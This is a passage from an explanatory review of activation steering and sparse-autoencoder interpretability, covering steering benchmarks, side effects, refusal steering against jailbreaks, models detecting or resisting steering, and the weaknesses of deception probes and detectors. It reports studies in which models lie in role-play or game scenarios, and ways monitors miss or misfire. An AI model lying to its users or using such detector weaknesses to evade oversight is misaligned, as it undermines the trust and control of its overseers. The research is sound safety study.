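Their labels come from 11 question-and-answer sites on Stack Exchange, including those on cooking, law and physics, where users tag each post with its topics. For each of about 131,000 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of tokens in each post at which the latent was active. A latent that is often active in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others gets the label "baseball". They dropped rare tags and any latents that had almost no effect on the next token, and kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag.

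On several of the sites, these latents scored roughly 0.6, about the same as LoRA in AxBench. More lenient scoring is unlikely to explain this, because when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The selected latents also did better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so some of the improvement comes from the choice of latents, not just from the new labels.

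The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, though, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench, which used more awkward concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their simpler ones. Prompting scored higher with the simpler concepts than it had in AxBench, and LoRA might have too. LoRA was also the weakest fine-tuning method in the original comparison. Prompting remained ahead of SAE steering in the new tests, and Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with their procedure.

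The need for labelled data also removes much of the method's original appeal. SAEs were attractive because they find features without anyone having to name them first. The new procedure needs thousands of texts that people have already tagged by topic. Stack Exchange users have done this for baseball and organic chemistry, but there is no obvious equivalent for deception or sabotage. A developer who does have labelled examples of a concept could use them to train a LoRA or a ReFT-r1 vector for exactly that concept. The SAE procedure instead returns whichever 50 concepts match best, while AxBench uses 500 that the researchers chose without knowing which ones would work.

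Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, made mistakes. When they turned up a latent for Spain and asked for a code example, the model included a comment and a greeting in Spanish, but the judge gave no points for the concept. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates rated some aspects of the answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another. Such errors would make all the scores noisier without necessarily changing the ranking.

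### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with clearer latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 3B), using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active latents per token.

To measure interpretability, they had a language model write a description of each latent from examples, then use it to predict which new passages would activate the latent. More accurate predictions earned a higher score. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring, on 100 latents per SAE.

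They then checked whether the more interpretable SAE in each of the 4,005 possible pairs also steered better. Kendall's rank coefficient is 1 if this holds for every pair, −1 if it holds for none, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Here it was 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

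The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54, and was not detectable among those with 520 or more active latents per token. It was also stronger for Qwen (0.46) than for the smaller Gemma (0.22).

Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with no effect on the output were obscuring the relationship between interpretability and steering. To filter these out, they turned up one latent at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed. Selecting latents that caused large changes improved steering scores by an average of 52.5 per cent over Arad and colleagues' method. Some of that gain may be luck, because the procedure tries several groups of latents and keeps the best group for each SAE. Surprisingly, among the latents that steer well, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

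This is consistent with the difference between detecting a concept and promoting it, since the interpretability score measures only how well descriptions predict when a latent is active. A high score is at best a weak reason to choose an SAE.

Steering may not require training a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use the vectors that MLP neurons already add to the residual stream. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selects neurons by both the text that activates them and what they contribute to the output, so the method needs no labelled examples. They report, in November 2026, that these vectors steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually do worse than classifiers trained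 on labelled examples.

That result weakens the case for SAEs, whose main justification was that neurons are too hard to interpret. It is less of a challenge to prompting, because the trained tools in the comparison are methods like SAEs and steering vectors, most of which did far worse than a plain instruction on AxBench.

### When the model represents the answer but does not give it

A prompt can make a model mention dinosaurs, so there is little reason to use steering for that. Steering would be more useful for correcting mistakes when the model's activations contain the right answer but its output does not. A prompt can't easily do this, because the developer would have to know in advance which answers are wrong.

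Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on medical triage, the task of picking out patients who need urgent help. They collected 400 short cases, of which physicians judged 144 hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, an openly available model, identified 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent) in its answers. Yet a probe trained on its activations at layer 23 separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

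The researchers then tried four ways of editing activations to correct the missed hazards. One of them used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. Before any editing, it recognised 35 per cent of the hazards.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: suppress hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
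| Steerling-8B: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen: clamp 20 hazard-related SAE latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift activations at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Qwen: add a contrast vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The Steerling edits were no better than random ones, and in both cases the model lost a larger share of its correct detections than it gained. Edits to hazard-related concepts worked best when they suppressed the concepts, although one would have expected amplifying them to help. The contrast vector for Qwen was the only clear success, with a net gain of 15 cases, but it left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. At strength 1 it corrected 5 cases and lost 5, while a random direction of the same strength corrected 7. Basu and colleagues tried no strength above 10, so a stronger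 push might have done more.

Basu and colleagues conclude that steering may be fundamentally limited as a way to correct errors, but their experiments are weaker evidence for this than the title suggests. The clearest problem is the SAE, which they trained on about 63,000 activations, all from the same 400 cases. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a one-layer model. The SAE was also not very sparse, with 1,455 of its 16,384 latents active per token. Clamping 20 of these latents had no effect, but this is little evidence about how better SAEs would perform.

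The probe's near-perfect score also calls for some caution. Half of the cases were vignettes written by a physician, and half were real messages from patients. The vignettes included 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages included 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that could only tell vignettes from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, but some of its success may come from differences in style rather than medical danger.

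Basu and colleagues computed the vector that worked best from the difference between hazards that Qwen had caught and hazards that it had missed. Its cosine similarity to the probe's direction, which separates hazardous from harmless cases, was 0.50, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. So the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one steered the model along the probe's direction, which detects hazards so well. Probe directions did badly in AxBench, which gives some reason to expect little from doing so.

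Despite these problems, the result matters for using interpretability in oversight. Basu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to detect anomalies and malfunctions. A probe like theirs might help them do that without editing the model, for instance by flagging a case for a nurse to review. But none of the four methods came close to reliably correcting the model's answers automatically.

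### Larger models, longer tasks and hostile users

The models in AxBench, in its follow-ups by Jørgensen and Hansen and by Wang and colleagues, and in the triage study have at most 9 billion parameters. Commercial systems are far larger. In AxBench, prompting improved with model size while steering stayed the same. If that pattern continued, the gap would be wider in commercial systems, but two sizes of a single model family are weak evidence for this projection. None of these studies tested the Recursive Feature Machine, with which Davarmanesh and colleagues got success rates of about 95 per cent by their own measure.

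The tasks are also short. An AxBench answer stops at 128 tokens, perhaps 100 words, and the triage answers stop at 300 tokens. A model that works as an agent may write many thousands of tokens, use software tools, and read the results. A vector that makes one paragraph slightly less fluent could do more damage over such a long task, where one error can spoil every later step. But steering could also hold up better than a prompt, because the software applies the vector at every token, while an instruction at the start of a long conversation may lose its influence.

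Also, most of the concepts are topics, and it is much easier to check whether an answer mentions alcohol than whether it is honest. The scoring assumes that the concept should appear in the text, but developers worried about safety more often want to keep something out.

Perhaps the most important thing AxBench leaves out is resistance to users who try to defeat the control. Wu and colleagues mention this resistance as a reason to want an alternative to prompting. Users can get around a model's instructions with jailbreaks, which are messages written to make the model ignore them. A user's message can't remove a steering vector, although it might counteract the vector's effect. AxBench includes only cooperative users, so a method that was worse at inserting topics but harder for users to override would get no credit for its resistance.

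## What else changes when a feature is edited?

Strengthening a model's refusal feature is an obvious defense against hostile users. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after layer 6, then asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails. The model refused, and fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers clamped candidates from this group, measured refusals on 250 test prompts, and chose latent 22373, which had the strongest and most consistent effect.

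| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model was much harder to misuse. It also refused many harmless requests, as one would expect from strengthening a refusal feature. Its lower scores on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks are more surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers, only more wrong ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options where guessing would score 25 per cent, the steered model picked option C far more often than any other.

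To check whether refusal is unusually entangled with the model's other abilities, O'Brien and colleagues turned up a latent for philosophy instead. Benchmark scores sometimes fell even further, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The SAE's reconstruction loss cannot explain the damage, because the researchers kept the part of each activation that the SAE could not rebuild. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, with its refusals of harmful requests rising from 60 to 80 per cent and its MMLU score falling from 68 to 59 per cent.

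The SAE was small, though, and the researchers chose layer 6 because the SAE trained best there, not because steering worked best there. A larger SAE or a later layer might do less damage.

### Why an edit spreads

Suppose software adds α times a direction d to the residual stream. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation for the resulting change in some latent j in a later layer:

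`change in latent j ≈ α × (g_j · d)`

Here g_j is the gradient of latent j, the direction in which a small change to the residual stream raises its value fastest. The change in latent j is zero only if g_j and d are perpendicular, and under superposition many directions are only nearly perpendicular. Suppose α is 10, both vectors have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.05. Latent j then rises by 0.5, which could be enough to activate a latent that is normally at zero. Among tens of thousands of latents, many may overlap with d by at least that much.

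Attention and MLPs in later layers then read the altered stream, so their outputs change too. *Steering Awareness* measures this effect in a version of Gemma 2 9B that the researchers had fine-tuned to detect steering. They added a vector at layer 28 and compared the activations at layer 41 with and without it. The difference had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 to the added vector, which means most of the change at layer 41 was in other directions.

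Strong steering also produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, so later layers were never trained to handle them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured how much steering changed activations in Qwen3 1.7B. Activations at the steered layer had an average length of about 1,600 across their prompts. Subtracting a vector of length 1,000 made them 57 per cent longer on average and left them with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the originals.

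The size of an edit explains only part of the damage it does. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strongly suppressed one latent in Llama 3.1 8B, 3 of 24 answers to unrelated tasks, such as writing a soup recipe, broke down. When they used random directions of the same length instead, none of 120 answers did. Suppressing the latent also reduced the variety of the vocabulary to 27 per cent of normal, while random directions reduced it only to 90 per cent. In Qwen, however, a random direction reduced variety as much as a single latent did. Learned directions may do more damage in some models because later layers are especially sensitive to them.

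### Side effects at moderate strength

Weaker steering should avoid the worst of this. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to find out how weak it has to be. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 latents related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, MMLU accuracy barely changed between −5 and 5. Outside that range, it fell sharply.

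Within the safe range, steering could still change what the model said about social groups. Two latents, labelled "neutrality" and "multiple perspectives", lowered the scores for all nine kinds of bias in a standard question set. Turning up the multiple-perspectives latent to 5 reduced age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent without making the answers less accurate.

Other latents affected attributes that nobody had targeted. Raising a latent for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. A latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a latent for concerns about immigration increased them by only 3.9 per cent. The anti-abortion latent did not appear to be active on text about immigration, so its label did not indicate this effect.

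An evaluation finds only the side effects it was designed to measure, so a developer who had checked only MMLU would have missed these changes. The study covered 29 latents out of millions, with five evaluations. It estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so small effects could easily be noise. The software also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood the question as well as how it answered.

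### What a label leaves out

Researchers often check a latent's label by steering with it once, at a typical strength, and seeing whether the text changes as expected. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this covers one cell of a larger grid. Its columns are different strengths, positive and negative, and its rows are different edits: the latent alone, several latents together, and a random direction of matching size.

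One latent in Gemma 2 2B is labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active when the model writes that, as an AI, it has no feelings. When researchers asked the model open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it, 97 per cent of its unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. Turning the latent down reduced this to 61 per cent, as the label would suggest. But the model now wrote as "we" in every answer, compared with 6 per cent before, and the text was otherwise as varied as usual. The label correctly describes when the latent is active, but nobody could have predicted the change to "we" from it.

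In Qwen, turning *up* a latent with the same label reduced disclaimers from 88 to 34 per cent and made the model write like a contemplative philosopher. The evidence here is weaker because only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no further clear cases, but Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style, so it isn't known how many labels are incomplete in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also based the labels on the models' answers to their own prompts. Labels based on a larger and more varied collection of text might have been better.

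Editing several latents at once can cause damage that doesn't appear when each is edited alone. In Qwen, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact when the researchers suppressed any one of three latents (for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder). When they suppressed all three at the same setting, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless codes in place of content. A recipe for tomato soup, for example, called for "Tomato Vc. 100+". This happened in none of 360 answers when they suppressed other sets of three latents, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions that distorted the activations about as much.

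Part of this comes from the larger total distortion. When one latent was suppressed strongly enough to match the overall distortion, 1 of 90 answers contained the codes, and the confidence intervals for the two rates touch. Either way, testing each edit separately is not enough for a developer who wants to run several together.

Automatic checks can also miss broken text. Common detectors look for very short answers and for words repeated many times in a row. At settings where vocabulary variety had fallen to about a third of normal, they flagged no failures because the model was repeating whole phrases instead of single words.

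### Predicting side effects in advance

Running all these tests on every latent would take a lot of computing time. In a June 2026 paper, Duan asks whether statistics that are quick to calculate can identify the well-behaved latents before anyone steers with them.

Duan sampled 300 latents from each of four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, and added each latent's direction at the last token of Wikipedia passages. Stability measures how similar the change in next-token scores is across passages, and spread measures how many latents in a later layer change noticeably. Duan tried to predict both from properties of the latent, including how closely other directions cluster around its own, how often it is active together with other latents, and how strongly its direction affects token scores by itself.

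A regression on these statistics was used to rank latents that were not used to fit it. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.59 for stability, depending on the model, and 0.38 to 0.63 for spread. A perfect ranking would score 1 and an uninformative one 0. The regression did better than predictions based only on how often or how strongly a latent is active, but its correlations are well below 1, so editing a latent could still have harmful effects that it did not predict.

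To test whether such predictions would be useful in practice, Duan used new passages to compare the latents predicted to behave best with those predicted to behave worst.

| Model | Stability, predicted best / worst | Spread per unit of effect, predicted best / worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
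| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

In Llama, the screen reduced spread by about a quarter but did not improve stability. It improved both only in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the regression for each new model by steering with a few hundred of its latents. The screen could shorten a list of candidates, but the developer would still need to test them, especially since the number of latents that move does little to show whether, for instance, age bias increases.

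### The same edit on different prompts

The stability scores in the two larger models are low even for the latents selected by the screen. A score of 0.22, out of a maximum of 1, means that the same edit changed the next-token scores very differently from passage to passage.

Contrast vectors have a similar problem. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested them on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using 40 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, where one option expresses the trait. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the model's score for that option minus its score for the other. The slope of this difference against steering strength shows how well steering works. A negative slope on a question means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

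Several of the sets had negative slopes for almost half of their questions. An average can hide this. If the slope is 3 for 60 per cent of questions and −1 for the other 40 per cent, the average is 1.4, which looks like a success.

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that the option with the trait was A as often as B. Even so, some vectors worked better when it was A and others when it was B. For several traits, this accounted for much of the variation between questions, so those vectors had captured something besides the trait. Vectors also tended to work less well when the researchers added instructions encouraging or discouraging the trait to the prompt.

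*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that looks for the causes of this unreliability in the models' activations, notes that in these results the vectors transferred best to new prompts when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. But developers usually want steering for behaviour that the model does not already show.

Tan and colleagues measured scores for single letters in older models, and a negative slope does not necessarily change the model's answer. But in the triage experiment by Basu and colleagues, steering also turned some of a newer model's correct answers into wrong ones.

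### Do models notice or resist steering?

Developers sometimes steer a model to test it, and usually assume that it can't detect the steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests that assumption in Gemma 3 27B. Researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one. At a steering strength of 2, the model reported an injection in 10.8 per cent of steered runs and in none of the unsteered ones. At a strength of 4, it detected 242 of the 500 concepts at least 32 per cent of the time.

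Gemma could detect injected concepts only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that, it reported detecting something in about 40 per cent of runs, whether or not a concept had been injected. A similar test on another model traced the change to training on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt asked only whether anything seemed unusual, without mentioning injections, the model detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms. So there is little evidence that models detect steering without being asked about it. But the ability may be easy to strengthen, since adding one trained vector of constants to Gemma raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts.

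Models can also detect an edit after it has ended. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), which mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the researchers steered the model only while it processed earlier text and switched the steering off before it wrote anything, but the model could still detect the edit.

Fine-tuning makes models far more reliable at detecting steering. *Steering Awareness* trained seven models to report it. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 96 per cent of injections with no false alarms, up from 8 per cent before training. In tests on Gemma, however, a trained detector worked only for vectors that pointed in similar directions to the contrast vectors it had learned from. It detected 1 per cent of vectors from one common alternative method.

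Detecting an edit did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards wrong answers to factual questions, they succeeded 35 per cent of the time with the trained version and 21 per cent with the original. This is partly because the original often became incoherent at high steering strengths, while the trained version kept writing fluently and gave the wrong answer.

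A model can sometimes recover from steering without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary tasks while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, this time mostly about probability, even though the steering continued. Llama restarted in 7.4 per cent of steered answers and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent. It never restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. Four smaller models recovered less than 1 per cent of the time.

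The simplest explanation for this is that the model reads its own text, rather than sensing the interference. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to an unsteered copy of Llama, which restarted more often than the steered one and succeeded in about 95 per cent of its attempts. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because the steered model stayed on topic better after a correction than after an equally long on-topic beginning that the researchers supplied. On a relevance scale, its continuations scored 54.5 after a correction and 30.4 after a supplied beginning, compared with 8.7 for steering with no such beginning.

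A recovery rate of 3.8 per cent would hardly affect most uses of steering, but an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised it to 14.8 per cent. The count includes only answers in which the model openly starts again. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same tendency could undo steering meant to make a model safer, since the model can't distinguish helpful edits from harmful ones, but they did not test this. They also didn't test reasoning models, which often correct themselves anyway and might recover more.

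### What a developer would have to measure

Before calling an edit a control, a developer should check that it works both ways. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction that controls a behaviour should produce the behaviour, and removing the direction should suppress it. If only the addition works, the model probably has other ways to produce the behaviour.

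The developer would also need to know how often the edit backfires on prompts like those real users send. Finding this out can take hundreds of prompts. If an edit backfires on 1 prompt in 100, a test with 100 randomly chosen prompts has a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem. With 300 prompts, the chance is 5 per cent.

Side effects are harder to cover because nobody can list everything that might change. At a minimum, the tests should include unrelated tasks, harmless requests that the model might now refuse, and attributes close to the target. They should also include harmful requests, because steering can weaken a model's safety training. The tests should use the strength the developer plans to deploy, with all other planned edits switched on, and compare the results with those from steering along a random direction of the same size.

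O'Brien and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by steering only when a separate classifier flags the prompt. Suppose the classifier catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. With their results for the higher setting, the combined system would refuse 0.9 × 96.0 + 0.1 × 58.3, or about 92 per cent, of harmful requests, and 0.05 × 68.4 + 0.95 × 6.0, or about 9 per cent, of harmless ones. That is far better than steering all the time, which refuses 68.4 per cent of harmless requests. But the calculation assumes that the classifier and the model make mistakes independently, and a well-disguised harmful request may well get past both.

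## When does a finding about a model's internals count as evidence?

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that its model has a "deception" feature. That statement could mean anything from a correlation in the activations to a guarantee about the whole model. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test it needs | For a "deception" feature |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | Accuracy on examples kept out of training | The feature is active when the model lies and inactive when it is honest |
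| The feature affects behaviour | Edits to the feature, compared with matched edits to other directions | Suppressing it makes the model lie less, and similar edits elsewhere do not |
| The explanation covers most of the behaviour | Share of the effect that the explanation accounts for | Most of the model's lying depends on the feature |
| The harmful tendency is absent | Coverage of the whole model | The feature stays inactive, and nothing else in the model could produce a lie |

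### Reading deception from the activations

Researchers test the weakest claim by labeling some of a model's answers as deceptive and others as honest. They fit a probe or pick a latent on part of the data, then measure its accuracy on the rest. Good results are fairly easy to get. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's activations under instructions to be truthful and instructions to deceive, and found a few SAE latents that separated the two conditions with little overlap.

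But the model had just read an instruction to lie, so these latents may detect the instruction rather than the lying. Testing on held-out examples doesn't expose the problem, because those examples contain the same instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. Trying to find one probe for every kind of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 from picking the best probe for each kind with hindsight.

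SAEs haven't helped much here. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes that used SAE latents from Gemma 2 27B mostly matched probes on the raw activations or did slightly worse.

A more basic problem is that nobody has a good set of labelled examples of deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper compares this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog misleads its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be doing something equally simple. To find out, a researcher would have to change what the other party seems to know and see whether the behaviour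 changes.

Many test sets also ask the model to play a role. In one example, the model is a secret service agent, and the president asks whether there has been a breach at a facility holding classified documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, so it was probably writing fiction. In another case, Gemma 3 27B had to answer a question about viruses with a single letter, after the user said that the right answer would help him build a bioweapon. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan, which a model trying to deceive him would be unlikely to do.

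A prompt can change what a model treats as true. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, Gemini kept to this claim so firmly that Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed its belief about its identity. If so, the answer "I am Qwen" was honest. A probe trained on a mixture of such cases could be very accurate on held-out examples and still detect role play rather than dishonesty.

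### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Suppose someone solved the labelling problem and built a detector that catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, 99 per cent of its alarms would be right. In real use, deception might occur in only 1 answer in 1,000. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 would then be deceptive, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, would be right.

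An alarm would still be a good reason to examine the answer, since it raises the chance of deception from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent, but 9 per cent is too low to justify accusing the model of deception. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 honest answers. An auditor therefore needs the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and an estimate of how common the behaviour is, as well as the detector's accuracy on a benchmark.

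### Testing whether the feature affects lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to control lying with features already labelled as relevant to it. They adapted a board game with secret roles and gave each model the transcript of a game in which it was the hidden leader of one side. The other players asked which side it was on, and an honest answer would probably have lost it the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

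When the researchers examined lies with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most cases, though one for secrecy was reliably active. They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents whose labels related to deception. Whether they turned these latents up or down, the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they turned down the banana latent.

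These experiments used only 2 to 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The result is good evidence against relying on the labels, but weaker evidence that Llama has no deception feature, because the SAE may have missed it or the steering may have been too weak. The Recursive Feature Machine results showed that a model can seem impossible to steer towards a concept until someone finds a better vector.

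A successful edit needs checking too. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model either reveals a secret key or conceals it. The researchers kept the 112 features that changed the outcome when used for steering. But a model close to the borderline may change its answer after almost any disturbance, so some of the 112 may have been kept by chance. The design therefore needs a comparison, and the researchers tested the ten features that occurred most often against 100 random groups of ten others. If all 101 groups were equally good, the chosen group would come first only about 1 per cent of the time.

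The controls should disturb the activations as much as the feature does, at several strengths, as in the steering grids of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen. The prompts should be new, since a feature picked for its effect on certain prompts will appear effective on them. Even a positive result under these conditions would show only that the feature affects whether the model reveals a key. It might be a feature for keeping secrets or for following the developer's instructions, and a model can do both honestly.

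### How much a label or an SAE score proves

Labelling a latent "deception" based only on the passages where it is most active is especially risky, because those passages are often *about* deception, such as scenes of betrayal in a novel. A model can deceive without using such language, for example by falsely writing "I am a Snail".

Researchers test labels, for example by having a language model use the label to predict where the latent will be active, as Wang and colleagues did. In a version called fuzzing, they mark words in a set of passages, and the language model has to judge which marks correctly show where the latent is active. If it does well, it seems natural to conclude that the SAE has found a concept learned by the model under study.

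Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this conclusion in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They copied models from Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the copies' weights with random numbers. These numbers had the same mean and variance as the original weights, but the copies had learned nothing. In one version, even the table of token vectors was random. The researchers then trained SAEs on the activations of the real and random models. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each SAE and to perform the fuzzing test.

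For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The difference was clearer in smaller models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell trained one-layer models from random ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random vector each time any token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

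In the random copies, the word "river" still entered the model as the same vector each time, and the random layers seem to have kept it distinct from other words. So an SAE can find a latent for "river", and the label "the word river" will predict its activity very well. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to be active on just one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features.

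The result means that an auditor can't tell from a high label score whether a "deception" latent represents an intention to deceive or the word "deceive". It doesn't mean that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The number of different tokens that activate the latent would be more useful, and running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the score arises without training.

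Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used properly trained models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and randomised part of the SAE. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in some SAEs and froze the encoder in others. In a looser version, they let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from those values. A fully trained SAE should do much better than any of these.

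| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines were only partly random, since training could still adjust the rest of the SAE. The looser version also let each direction move, as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. That left plenty of room to learn, because such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another vector at right angles to the random start. The scores therefore don't prove that trained dictionaries are arbitrary, but anyone who offers such a score as evidence should report the random baseline beside it.

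Korznikov and colleagues also cite several studies that found that SAEs depend heavily on their random starting values. An auditor who trained a second SAE on the same activations might find two "deception" latents, or none. Finding a similar latent in several training runs is a sensible minimum requirement, but it wouldn't show what the latent means, because a latent for a common word would probably appear in every run too.

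### When several explanations fit

A feature can affect lying and still explain little of it. Suppose a model lies in 60 of 100 test conversations when it has something to gain, and in 4 of 100 when it doesn't. The incentive produces 56 extra lies. If ablating the deception feature reduces the total from 60 to 46, ablation removes 14 of the 56, or 25 per cent. The edit has passed the causal test, but the other three quarters of the incentive's effect comes from somewhere else or survives because another part of the model takes over.

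To catch such substitutes, researchers can also reverse the test by leaving the feature alone and disabling everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the explanation is nearly complete, the model should still tell most of the 56 lies.

Substitutes are likely because models do many things at once. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example of asking a model which sport Michael Jordan played. The model probably looks up the fact, but the word "Jordan" alone also makes "basketball" more likely, and so does basketball being a common sport. An explanation that included only the lookup would be correct but incomplete, and a similarly incomplete explanation of a lie could omit the parts that matter.

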